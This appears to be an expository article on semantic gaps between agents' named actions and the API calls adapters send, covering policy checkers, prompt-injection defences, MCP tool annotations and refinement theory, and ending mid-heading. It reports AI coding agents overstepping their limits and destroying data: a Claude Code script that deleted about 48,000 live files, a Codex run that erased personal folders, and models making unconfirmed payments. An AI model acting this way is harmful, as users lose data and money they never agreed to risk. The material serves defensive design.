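# Semantic gaps between narrow agent actions and the API calls that implement them

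## Action languages, adapters and why the adapter is trusted

When software lets an AI agent act on an online service, a semantic gap is any real effect of the agent's action beyond those the action is supposed to have. Such gaps arise where the agent can request only a few named actions, such as "remove this document", and ordinary code turns each one into requests to the service. The service carries out those requests whatever the action is called, so "remove this document" could delete a whole folder or give new people access to a file.

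### From a user's words to a change in the service

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. The model produces only text, and the program around it supplies the tools. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the program gives the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured call that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The program then executes the call and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next.

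Many tools use an application programming interface, or API, which is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Each request is an API call, and the service that receives it (such as a file store, a mail service or a cloud host) is the provider. Because an API call names an operation and its arguments, the provider can reject malformed calls and record the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore ranks APIs as the most legible way for an agent to act, but adds that this structure does not make an action correct, since the arguments can have the right form but the wrong meaning.

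A credential is the secret, often a token, that a program attaches to its calls so that the provider can recognise the account behind them. It usually permits more than the task requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose job is to summarise the issues of one engineering project, but whose credential can read many projects, so the provider treats a read of any of them as valid.

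An action language narrows that reach before any call leaves. It is a fixed set of named actions with typed arguments, and the agent can ask for nothing else. The adapter is the code that turns one action of the language into one or more API calls. (Much of the literature simply calls the actions "tools", and treats the adapter as part of the tool or calls it a connector.)

Suppose an agent that manages a person's files has an action remove_document(d), defined as moving document d to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and changing nothing else. The user writes, "Get rid of the old lease draft." The agent searches the files, finds the draft and requests remove_document with the draft's identifier as d. A checker, a program separate from the model, compares this request with a policy, which might require that d belong to the user and that the identifier come from the user's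 own files rather than a stranger's email. If the policy allows the action, the adapter picks an operation from the provider's API, fills in its parameters, attaches the credential and sends the call. The provider verifies the credential, changes its stored data and returns a response, which the adapter converts into a result for the agent.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may be separate parties. This raises an old computer security problem called the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary uses its authority to perform an operation that the original requester had no right to.

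### What a checker can do with named actions

A checker can do little without a list of meaningful actions. Some agents operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies at that level. Shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system executes, raise a similar difficulty. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares each tool call with a formal policy before the tool runs. In their attack tests, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, including general shell commands, so it could only refuse those calls.

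At the opposite extreme, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an "action-selector" agent, which only translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls. Rules for such an agent can be very short. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied single-domain agents and "symbolic guardrails", the checks that plain program code can make on their calls. A typical one runs before cancel_ticket(user, ticket) and verifies that the ticket belongs to the user. They examined the policies of three benchmarks: an airline service desk, a voice assistant in a car, and a medical-records assistant whose policy was generated by language models for the study. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks.

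Hong and colleagues also used the medical-records benchmark to compare how GPT-5 performed with two generic tools for sending web requests, with eight named tools, and with the same eight tools plus guardrails.

| Tools | Runs with a violation | Same, with a manipulative user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Eight named tools | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| Eight named tools with guardrails | 0% | 0% | 67% |

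The zeros are true by construction, since the guardrails reject exactly the calls that the study counts as violations. The drop from 39% to 23% is more informative, though the study could not classify a further tenth of the generic runs. Names alone seem to help a little, but they help much more when checks can be attached to them. A better model also breaks fewer rules, but it could still break any of them. On the airline benchmark, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%.

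The ownership check on cancel_ticket does not cover what the tool itself does. Hong and colleagues wrapped the guardrails around the tools that came with the airline benchmark. If the function inside the wrapper also cancelled the return flight, the ownership check would still pass.

### Checking where the arguments come from

Two other designs check more than argument values. Both address prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other text the agent will read.

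*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends Google DeepMind's CaMeL, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first sees the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program in restricted Python. The second has no tools; it reads untrusted text and extracts values of a fixed form, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a small Python function called a policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for remove_document could refuse any argument d that came from an incoming message, even if the plan were sound.

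According to Christodorescu and colleagues, CaMeL's key assumption is that the agent has "semantically-meaningful tools". This assumption is easy to see in the CaMeLoT extension, which converts the plan into a finite-state model before anything runs. A model checker then searches that model for forbidden sequences, such as isolating a computer from the network before anyone has confirmed the alert. The model treats a tool call as a single step and records only that the tool has been called, that its result now exists, and where that result came from. A plan containing remove_document(d) would yield the fact "remove_document called", but no fact about what happened to any document.

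Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, go further towards a true action language. Their planner writes its whole plan in a language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model extract data from text, display something, branch, and loop. Tool arguments may contain references to data but no arithmetic and no functions of the planner's own. Only the tool steps can cause outside effects. A checker follows two labels through the plan, one for how confidential a value is and one for how far to trust it, and a deterministic interpreter then executes exactly the plan that passed. For a tool f with input x, the rule is

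C(x) ⊑ C_in(f) and I_in(f) ⊑ I(x).

The rule requires x to be no more confidential than f has permission to receive and at least as trustworthy as f requires. The label of x also covers the conditions under which the step runs, so an attacker cannot get around the rule by controlling the test in a branch while leaving d unchanged. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, the rule cut successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because legitimate plans also need outside data.

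Girrens and Wang trust the policy for each tool and the binding between a tool's name and its implementation. The policy labels what goes into the tool and what comes out, but not what the tool changes. An optional mode of SPA shows how much depends on the binding. In this mode, the planner works with imagined tools, and a model later writes code that fits each one to an installed tool. The system runs that code in a restricted interpreter and validates the form of every input and output. This validation catches a missing field, but it would not catch a "delete forever" in place of a "move to trash" with the same fields. About three quarters of the runs in this mode stopped before reaching this step because the system found no acceptable match.

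### Classifying calls after the agent has chosen them

In *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agent uses whatever tools its environment supplies, under whatever names. Before a call (u, θ) runs, with tool u and arguments θ, a "grounding" step classifies it as a semantic action ⟨a, E, R, C⟩. Here a is the class of action, E its effects, R the roles of its parameters and C the context. One rule can then cover every mail tool that sends a message. An ontology, here a formal vocabulary of actions and states, lists which states each class of action requires, establishes, invalidates or can observe.

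The checker's verdict is "forbidden" if the action exceeds the agent's authority, "waiting" if some required state is still missing, and "ready" otherwise. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to send payroll.pdf to Dora, and a planted email supplies an attacker's address with a claim that someone has already verified it. The claim does not count as evidence, so the verdict is "waiting". A contact lookup then returns Dora's real address, which conflicts with the attacker's, and the verdict becomes "forbidden". Xiong and colleagues recorded no successful attack across three benchmarks. On one of them, removing the shared classification lowered task completion in normal use by 34.1 percentage points. *AIRGuard* (2026) similarly maps each raw call to a label from a fixed vocabulary, together with the call's target and expected effect.

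The direction of the translation affects where errors occur. In an action language, the action is defined first and somebody must write a call that fits it, so a mistake in the adapter is code that does too much. SecureGARD starts with the call and needs a description that fits it, so a mistake in its grounding is a description that lists too few effects. Either mistake can cause the user to lose the same folder. After a successful call, SecureGARD also updates its store of facts from the effects that the ontology lists and from what the tool's structured response confirms, so an effect missing from both will be missing from the store too.

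### Why the adapter is trusted code

In security engineering, trusted code is code whose errors can break a guarantee because nothing else checks it. An action language is attractive largely because it reduces the need to trust the language model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor which is right 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. An adapter is much safer to trust because it is short, fixed in advance and open to review. But it runs after the checker and holds the credential. Once the checker has approved remove_document(d), the only remaining barrier is the provider's own test of whether the account may make the call. If the account can delete everything its owner has, a call that empties a folder will pass that test, just as a call that moves d to the trash would.

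A monitor with proofs about its code still depends on accurate declarations of what each tool does. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor around a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The application declares the effects of every tool, such as message.send(recipient) for a mail tool, and the monitor checks each declared effect against two lists of permissions before the tool runs. This depends on the condition that tools "must perform only declared effects". When they registered a batch deletion tool with fewer effects than it really has, the monitor let through an undeclared deletion, even though none of the proofs was wrong. This was a deliberate control in a small experiment, so it shows that one false declaration can let an undeclared effect past the monitor, but not how often real declarations are false.

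Sankar and colleagues proved a comparable theorem for their checker, which decides on a context c = (a, o, H), made up of the proposed call a, some observations o and the history H. If the checker allows the call, the theorem guarantees that c satisfies the policy. An adapter produces o by reading the provider's data, so the theorem holds for the world only as far as the adapter reads correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover what the tool does with a afterwards. For one benchmark, they wrote and reviewed contracts for 199 tools, specifying, among other things, which resources each call affects. The proofs do not cover this human work. In their customer-service tests, 72 of the 1,702 calls that never reached a tool stopped because of an adapter fault. These faults were harmless because the calls stopped, but an adapter that sends too broad a call raises no fault.

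Millstone and colleagues are the most explicit about where the trust boundary lies. Their system keeps the credential away from the agent and passes every call through a connector, which interprets raw traffic as an action such as "update this issue". They list both the connector and the provider's execution of the request as trusted, and they are right to include both. A careful reviewer can read an adapter and learn exactly which call it will send, but the effect of that call also depends on the provider's rules and the data the provider holds at that moment.

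For remove_document(d), the checker can establish that the user owns d and asked for its removal, but it approves only a name and an identifier. The adapter and the provider determine whether d is moved to the trash or permanently deleted, and whether anything else is removed with it. When does the API call do what the action specifies?

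## What an action promises and what its call does

An API call does what an action specifies if it produces every effect the action requires and only effects the action allows. A call's effects vary with the provider's data, so an exact definition has to include the provider's state.

Take an action a, with its arguments filled in, and a provider in state s. R(a, s) is the set of effects the action must have, and P(a, s) is the set it may have, so R is part of P. Together they make up the promised effects. E(a, s) is the set of real effects, meaning every change that follows when the adapter's calls run from state s. An adapter is faithful if

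R(a, s) ⊆ E(a, s) ⊆ P(a, s)

for every action in the language and every state the provider can reach. The semantic gap is the part of E that falls outside P:

gap(a, s) = E(a, s) ∖ P(a, s).

An adapter can also violate the left side of the condition by doing too little. If it reports that the lease draft is in the trash when the draft hasn't moved, the adapter is unfaithful, but there is no gap.

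The reachable states include those that other people create, such as when a colleague drops files into a shared folder a minute before the call. If the provider could respond in several ways, the condition must hold for each response. In some states the adapter can't do what the action requires, perhaps because someone has locked the document. The language's author can set R(a, s) to the empty set for those states, so that refusing and changing nothing counts as faithful. The author has to specify which states these are, because an adapter allowed to refuse everywhere would be faithful without ever doing anything.

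### The same call in two states

Suppose the language also has an action remove_folder(f), which promises to move folder f to the trash and change nothing else. The adapter uses the provider's "trash" operation, which moves a folder together with its contents. If f is empty, E has one member, the move of f, and the gap is empty. If f holds three documents, E has four members, and the gap consists of the three document moves. The adapter's code and the call it sends are the same in both cases, so a test that used an empty folder would pass without revealing the gap.

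The author could make the adapter refuse when f has contents, or widen the promise so that P(a, s) includes whatever f contains at that moment. Widening is easy, which is a reason to be wary of it. If P contains every possible effect, no adapter can ever have a gap, but the promise is too broad to be useful, because the user and the checker would be approving a removal without knowing its size.

### Refinement and what it overlooks

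Computer scientists call the comparison between a simple description and a complicated implementation "refinement". In *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972), Tony Hoare considered a program that stores a set of numbers as an array and a counter. He defined a function from each array to the set it represents, then proved that every procedure changes the represented set as the corresponding set operation should. The order of the array's elements doesn't matter, because the function ignores it. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991) treats systems that keep running. A refinement mapping takes each state of the detailed system to a state of the simple one. Each detailed step must correspond either to a step the simple system allows or to no change in the simple system's state.

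For an adapter, the mapping α takes the provider's state to the simpler state that the action language describes. If the language describes only documents and folders, α(s) is a list of which document is in which folder. If the adapter's calls take the provider from s to s′, that change passes the refinement test if the action permits a step from α(s) to α(s′).

On a provider where a document takes on the sharing settings of its new folder, move_document(d, f) can also change who has access to d. Moving a private draft into a folder that forty people can open gives all forty access to the draft. But α(s′) shows only that the draft is in f, as the action specifies, so the adapter passes. It would also pass if it sent a further call that published the draft on the web, because refinement always permits steps that leave the simpler state unchanged.

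The mistake here is in α, not the mathematics, because α discards the list of readers just as Hoare's function discards the order of the array. An author who relies on refinement must therefore choose an α that maps two provider states to different results whenever they differ in something the user cares about.

Security researchers know a related problem as the refinement paradox. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jeremy Jacob showed in 1989 that an implementation can correctly refine its specification and still lose the specification's security properties. For example, if a specification allows any reply to a request, an implementation can satisfy it by replying with a secret. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) explains that the difficulty arises because refinement concerns what a result should be, whereas confidentiality restricts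 how the result comes about. Adding readers to α doesn't remove this problem. An error message saying that a file called "Layoffs, March" is off limits changes nobody's permissions, but it reveals that the file exists. Confidentiality needs a separate check, and *Checking and Automating Confidentiality Theory in Isabelle/UTP* (2023) presents a tool that automates one for programs.

Comparing only the start and the end can also miss a leak. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a message-sending function whose complete run breaks no security rule, although another process can see a counter change partway through. An adapter might similarly upload a file with public access and then restrict it in a second call. Anyone could open the file between the two calls, so E(a, s) has to include changes that the adapter later reverses.

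### What "nothing else" covers

The words "changing nothing else" in the definition of remove_document are a frame condition, a statement of what an action must leave unchanged. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to represent actions in logic. A rule that painting a block makes it red doesn't imply that the block stays where it was, so that has to be stated separately. Writing out every such non-effect for m actions and n properties could take nearly m × n extra rules. A common remedy is to assume by default that whatever the rules don't mention as changing stays the same.

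An action language can use the same default, but its designers have to decide which state it covers. If it covers only the language's own state, it doesn't protect against the forty new readers, because the language has no notion of a reader. It has to cover the provider's state, including sharing lists, notification settings, version histories and invoices that no action ever mentions. Nobody can verify all of this from outside, because providers reveal only some of their state and other people may be changing it at the same moment. The promise should still cover all of it, even though tests can check only the visible part.

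Taken literally, however, the default makes almost every adapter unfaithful, since most providers record each call in an access log. It is better to count every change as an effect, including log entries, because some of them matter. For example, a document service might show a file's owner everyone who has opened it, so a colleague learns what the user is looking at. The routine entries can be covered by adding a standing allowance B to P(a, s) for all actions. An entry that only the provider's operators see can go into B, but one that a colleague sees should go in only if the language's author has decided to allow it.

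Billing effects have to be specified by amount as well as category. B can include a charge of a fraction of a cent per call, with a ceiling. A single call that retrieves a large archive could fall into the same category but produce a bill that the user would never have approved.

Marking a message as read is harder to justify. If read_message(m) clears the "unread" flag, a user who treats unread mail as a to-do list loses an item. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail on a server, has one form of the fetch command that sets the "seen" flag and another that doesn't, so an adapter can get the text without the side effect. Where such an alternative exists, there is little reason to include the effect in P.

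### "Safe" requests that deleted data

Browsers fetch web pages with GET, one of several request methods in HTTP, the protocol between browsers and websites. RFC 9110 (2022), the current HTTP standard, classifies GET as "safe", which means that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The server may still change something, such as the logs and statistics mentioned in *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers. RFC 9110 also gives the example of a click on an advertisement, which can charge the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the client isn't accountable for such additional behaviour because it did not ask for it.

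This settles who is to blame, but it doesn't limit what happens. In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Users of Backpack, an online organiser from the software company 37signals, soon reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's weblog Signal v. Noise, explained that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including those labelled "delete this". It worked from inside the user's own browser, so login pages didn't stop it. The confirmation prompt, "Are you sure you want to delete this?", was a script attached to the link, and the accelerator skipped it.

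Hicks (2005), in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that a few customers had complained of deleted accounts. Jason Fried, president of 37signals, acknowledged that deletions should technically use buttons rather than links. Google's Marissa Mayer said the accelerator ignored links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform a function usually contain one. She said Google would redesign the program if this assumption was wrong.

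The case fits the definition, although it involved no AI agent or action language. The accelerator's action was "fetch this page", which allows at most a log entry, but E contained a deletion. Google had relied on GET being read-only. The 37signals programmer David Heinemeier Hansson replied in the comments under the post that the standard only said GET "should not" do more than retrieve, and that many developers had thought a login was reason enough to depart from it. RFC 9110 now requires a site's owner to disable an unsafe action when the request uses a safe method. An adapter's author still can't assume that a particular provider complies just because a call uses GET.

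### What a vocabulary of effects must include

If the vocabulary has no term for a kind of change, that change can't appear in E, and the gap will look empty however large it is. Each row below gives a kind of change and two calls that look the same if the vocabulary has no term for it.

| Kind of change | Calls it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Whether, and for how long, someone can reverse the change | Moving a document to the trash; deleting it permanently |
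| Who can read or edit something | Moving a draft to a private folder; moving it to a shared one |
| Who receives a message | Cancelling a meeting silently; cancelling it and emailing every guest |
| What the user pays, with the amount | Reading a recent file; retrieving a large archive for a fee |
| What will happen later | Forwarding one message; creating a rule that forwards all future ones |

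The vocabulary also has to name the resource that each change affects, since "deletes something" could refer to the lease draft or the folder that contains it. It doesn't need an entry for every database row the provider rewrites. A reasonable test for including a change is whether a user who knew about it might have refused the action. How far E extends when one change triggers others is a separate question, because some later changes come from rules that the user or a third party set up.

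### Faults that resemble a semantic gap

Suppose the user finds last year's tax return missing. The agent may have confused two files and requested remove_document with the wrong identifier. In that case the adapter moved the requested document, as the action promised, so changing the adapter would not help. Actions that each work as intended can also fail in combination. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the trip is €100 over budget.

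An overpowered credential has no effect until someone uses it, but it determines how large the gap between an action and its call can become. A narrower credential reduces the possible damage, though even one limited to a single folder still allows a call to delete everything in it.

A confused deputy, by contrast, is an agent that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If a stranger's email persuades the agent to remove the tax return, the adapter may still do exactly what the action describes. The two faults can occur together when a call does more than the action describes and affects data that the requester could not have changed directly.

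A malicious adapter also has a gap by the formula, since its real effects exceed the allowed ones, but the remedy is different. Testing helps when the author is honest and will fix any extra effect the tests expose, but a dishonest author can write an adapter that passes the tests and deletes files afterwards. Users therefore have to protect themselves by controlling which code receives the credential.

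### Declaring effects in advance

Type-and-effect systems in programming languages offer a model for writing down what code may do. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988), by John Lucassen and David Gifford, describes a system in which a function's type covers the values it takes and returns, and its effect covers the regions of memory it may read or write. A compiler can use the effect to decide which computations it may safely reorder. It can also work out the effect from the function's code and reject a declaration that leaves something out. A checker usually can't inspect the code behind a call to a provider, so it accepts the effect the author declares.

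Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, applied the idea to agents in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks. Every tool has one of four effect types:

- A **pure** tool computes from its arguments alone, such as turning "next Friday" into a date.
- A **read** tool looks at data without changing it.
- A **write** tool makes a change that someone can correct later.
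- A **destructive** tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email is destructive under this scheme even though the mailbox only gains a message, because the recipients have read it. A separate flag records whether the tool is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Each tool also has a footprint, the set of resources it may read or write, given as patterns over its arguments. For example, the footprint of `update_event` is `event:{event_id}`, and `find_events` reads `event:*`, or all events.

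These declarations let a program evaluate an agent's behaviour without a human or a second model. The verifier replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the simulated office and applies three rules: the user must have confirmed every destructive call, no non-idempotent write may occur twice, and every write must follow a read of the data it changes. A task also fails if anything outside its goal has changed. This check is a frame condition over the whole office, and it requires access to all of the office's state, which a real provider rarely allows.

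A footprint depends only on an action's arguments, but P(a, s) also depends on the provider's state. For remove_folder(f), the pattern folder:{f} is too narrow whenever the folder has contents. The pattern document:* is always wide enough, but a checker can't use it to determine which documents the call will remove.

### Whether models act on declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained small language models on correct runs in the simulated office. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks and completed 53% of the tasks. After training, it made no such calls and completed 99%. They then gave several versions of the model 547 tasks in an online shop, with 17 tools absent from training.

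| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on office tools and filtered public examples | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Same as the second version, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less likely to ask before paying. In this first comparison of recipes, every trained version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the model having learned to confirm before using particular tool names, rather than before destructive actions in general. The second version in the table was not given the effect types, since its tool definitions contained only names, descriptions and parameters. Adding the effects to the descriptions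 lowered the count from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three other small models showed the same pattern, going from 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training to 45, 6 and 39 after it. The low starting figures are weak evidence of restraint, since these models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training and had few chances to make unconfirmed calls. All the models had four billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may transfer the habit better. The verifier identified these violations from the same declarations that had little influence on the models, so it makes sense for ordinary code to require confirmation when an action needs it.

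### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Declarations of this kind already exist outside simulations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which servers offer tools to agents, lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no annotations. readOnlyHint means the tool doesn't modify its environment. destructiveHint means it may make destructive changes, while a value of "false" means it only adds things. idempotentHint means repeating a call has no further effect, and openWorldHint means the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does. By default, a client should assume that an unannotated tool modifies its environment, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and may interact with outside entities.

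This vocabulary has no terms for several of the effects in the table above. Giving a stranger access to a document only adds an entry to a list, so on a literal reading, a developer could truthfully set destructiveHint to "false" for a tool that does this.

The annotations are also advisory. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. They now distinguish hints from contracts. A hint can help a client decide whether to show a warning, and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. They argue that a statement that is valuable only when true belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By that test, an adapter's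 promised effects are a contract. The maintainers are also considering whether some annotations should be computed at run time, which an action like remove_folder would need.

Tools often lack the annotations. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked every server with a remote address for its list of tools. They received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers and called none of the tools. One publisher supplied 45.0% of them and filled in every field. Without that publisher, 52.8% of the tools have at least one annotation, compared with 74.0% overall.

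The destruction field matters most to someone writing an adapter, but it is even less informative. It is present on 65.8% of the tools, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless for them. Only 12.9% have a destruction label that applies, and 3.1% are marked as possibly destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes either figure. Trofimov and Novikov measured only what authors declare, so the census doesn't measure how many of the other tools delete data.

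*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of 2,766 tools from 195 randomly chosen servers. Of these tools, 58.8% had no annotations, but none had a fatal error in the schema that defines its arguments. A client will therefore usually have what it needs to format a call, but often no statement of what the call does.

### Stronger labels, and what they establish

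In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose making such labels mandatory in MCP. Servers would have to declare each tool's capabilities (such as read-only or read-write), whether data is confidential, and whether outputs are trustworthy. In their example, a calendar agent can list events, update events and send email. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the treatment as the reason. The labels would let a program outside the agent block any flow of private data into a tool that writes to the outside world, or ask the user when a label is uncertain.

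They modelled this design in Alloy, a system-description language whose analyser searches all possible runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and harmless runs such as rescheduling an event and notifying the guests were still possible.

The search treats each tool as its label describes it. If the provider's "update event" call also emailed the new title to every guest, it could send out a title containing the diagnosis, even though nobody had labelled the tool as writing outside. Doshi and colleagues recognise that the labels need a reason to be trusted. They expect in-house labels to be reliable, suggest trusted vendors or certification for others, and hope it may eventually be possible to verify some labels against the tool's code.

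A declaration therefore fixes P but not E. It is still useful because, with P written down, a checker can refuse an action whose allowed effects are too broad, a reviewer can object to it, and a tester has a definite claim to refute. But whether E ⊆ P holds depends on the adapter and the provider, not on the declaration. In the Agenra experiment, for example, the deletion tool's description understated its effects. How often real tools depart from their descriptions has to be measured. For remove_folder(f), the author has to find out what the provider does to a folder that isn't empty.

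## Deletions that reach past the named object

There are four ways a delete call can destroy more than the object it names. It can delete a folder's contents, as on Google Drive, where permanently deleting a folder also deletes the user's own files inside it. It can follow links that lead out of a folder. The identifier can belong to a larger object than the caller thought, and the provider can delete backups along with the original.

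In each incident below, people or unconfined agents ran the deletion themselves, without an action language. The calls would have had the same effects if an adapter had sent them.

### Deleting a container

Drive's files.delete call takes a file ID. According to Google's *Method*, the reference page for the call, it permanently deletes the file without moving it to the trash. If the target is a folder, it also deletes every descendant that the user owns, including files in subfolders.

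Suppose a folder called Flat holds the lease draft, an inventory, a subfolder of 40 photographs, and a document that belongs to a flatmate. The adapter sends files.delete with the identifier of Flat. Drive checks that the user may delete the folder, then deletes it and everything in it except the flatmate's document, 44 objects in all. The flatmate's document survives but loses its place in the folder. A successful call returns an empty response, which doesn't show the adapter whether the call deleted one object or 44.

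Deleting a file also removes access for everyone the user has shared it with, according to Google's guide to deleting files. The flatmate, who may have been relying on the inventory, has now lost it too.

Moving Flat to the trash would leave 30 days to restore it. The folder's contents would move with it, but Drive labels everything in the trash "trashed" and only the items that someone put there directly "explicitlyTrashed". An adapter could use the two labels to report what else it had moved. To remove the draft permanently, however, an adapter might move it to the trash and then call emptyTrash, which takes no file identifier and permanently deletes everything in the trash, including whatever the user put there last week.

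A call can also delete a whole container when the caller wanted to remove only one thing inside it. In *Spike-Killer*, Zeng and Yang (2026) used an AI agent to investigate why a game stuttered on one Windows laptop, with a human approving the agent's changes. One step was to remove a leftover startup entry for remote-control software. Windows keeps such entries in the registry, a database of settings arranged in keys and values, much like folders and files. The machine-wide Run key holds one value for each program that starts when anybody logs in. The agent-assisted command deleted the whole key, including the startup entries for Windows Security, the sound driver and the game's anti-cheat software.

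Zeng and Yang don't give the exact command, but Windows' own "reg delete" shows how small the slip can be. With the option /v and a name, it deletes one value. Without /v, it deletes the key and everything in it. A check after the command found that the key was missing, and because someone had listed the entries beforehand, it was possible to rebuild them. Zeng and Yang drew four guards from the incident:

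1. Before anything runs, resolve the target to one exact object of a known type.
2. Refuse to delete a container when the request was to delete a value.
3. Save a complete copy of the original values.
4. Afterwards, compare the neighbouring entries, as well as the intended one, with what they should be.

The second guard would have prevented this deletion. The third and fourth resemble what rescued the laptop. Zeng and Yang want a deterministic program to enforce the guards, because a person can approve a command whose target is misleading. They had not finished that program, and a single incident isn't enough to estimate how often the guards would work. Still, the second guard is easy for an adapter to adopt, because if the action specifies a "value" and the call specifies a "key", the adapter can detect the mismatch before sending the call.

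### Following a link out of the folder

A Windows folder can contain a directory junction, a link that looks like an ordinary folder but redirects to another directory on the same machine. Deleting the junction itself doesn't harm that directory, but a program that empties a folder before deleting it can follow the junction and delete the files in the other directory.

Take a folder called mirror, which contains a junction, mirror\data, that points to live\data. A simple recursive delete runs as follows:

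1. The program lists what is in mirror. It deletes each file and opens each folder to do the same there.
2. It takes mirror\data for an ordinary folder and asks Windows for its contents.
3. Windows follows the junction and returns the contents of live\data.
4. The program deletes mirror\data\prices.csv, which is the same file as live\data\prices.csv.

Every path the program handled began with "mirror", so a safety check that compared only the text of the paths would have passed. The program has to resolve each path to its actual location.

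A developer described a loss of this kind on Reddit in September 2026 but later deleted the post. The surviving accounts are press reports, at least one of which quotes an archived copy. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, and the old mirror contained 614 junctions that pointed back to the live files.

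TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts that the project's script, build_mirror.py, could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror. This script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the mirror, and the other 48,218 were live files.

The deletion also reached the project's Git repository, which stores the earlier versions a developer would normally restore. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the folders holding Git's stored contents and history were gone. An index of 7,221 file paths survived, so Git could still list the files, but it could not restore them. The developer had not kept a proper copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

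The cleanup script had a safeguard against links, but reports disagree about why it failed. TechRadar reports that it protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. Centrum.cz reports that the script, written in Python, was supposed not to follow symbolic links, and a junction is not a symbolic link. It's impossible to be certain without the script, but Python's history makes the second explanation plausible. On Python's bug tracker, a user reported that os.path.islink, the standard test for a symbolic link, returned "False" for junctions, and that os.walk, the usual way to go through a folder tree, entered them. On that user's machine, one junction pointed back to its own parent, so the list of paths repeated "Application Data" many times.

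Python's developers fixed the standard library's recursive delete, shutil.rmtree. Sun (2021) confirmed in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows* that it now handles junctions like symbolic links. A later change, Python's *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*, gave programmers a direct way to test for them. But a script that walks the directory tree and deletes files itself isn't protected unless the person or agent writing it includes that test.

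Redirected folders may have caused a second loss. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes mapping Downloads, Documents and other personal folders from drive C to drive D. The user then gave OpenAI's Codex agent full access to the machine and asked it to move some source code from C to D. Free space on D rose from about 180 GB to 420 GB, and the Downloads folder was among the losses. A delete that followed the mapping would explain this, but so would a mistake about the path, and the post does not include the command.

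### One call, several kinds of object

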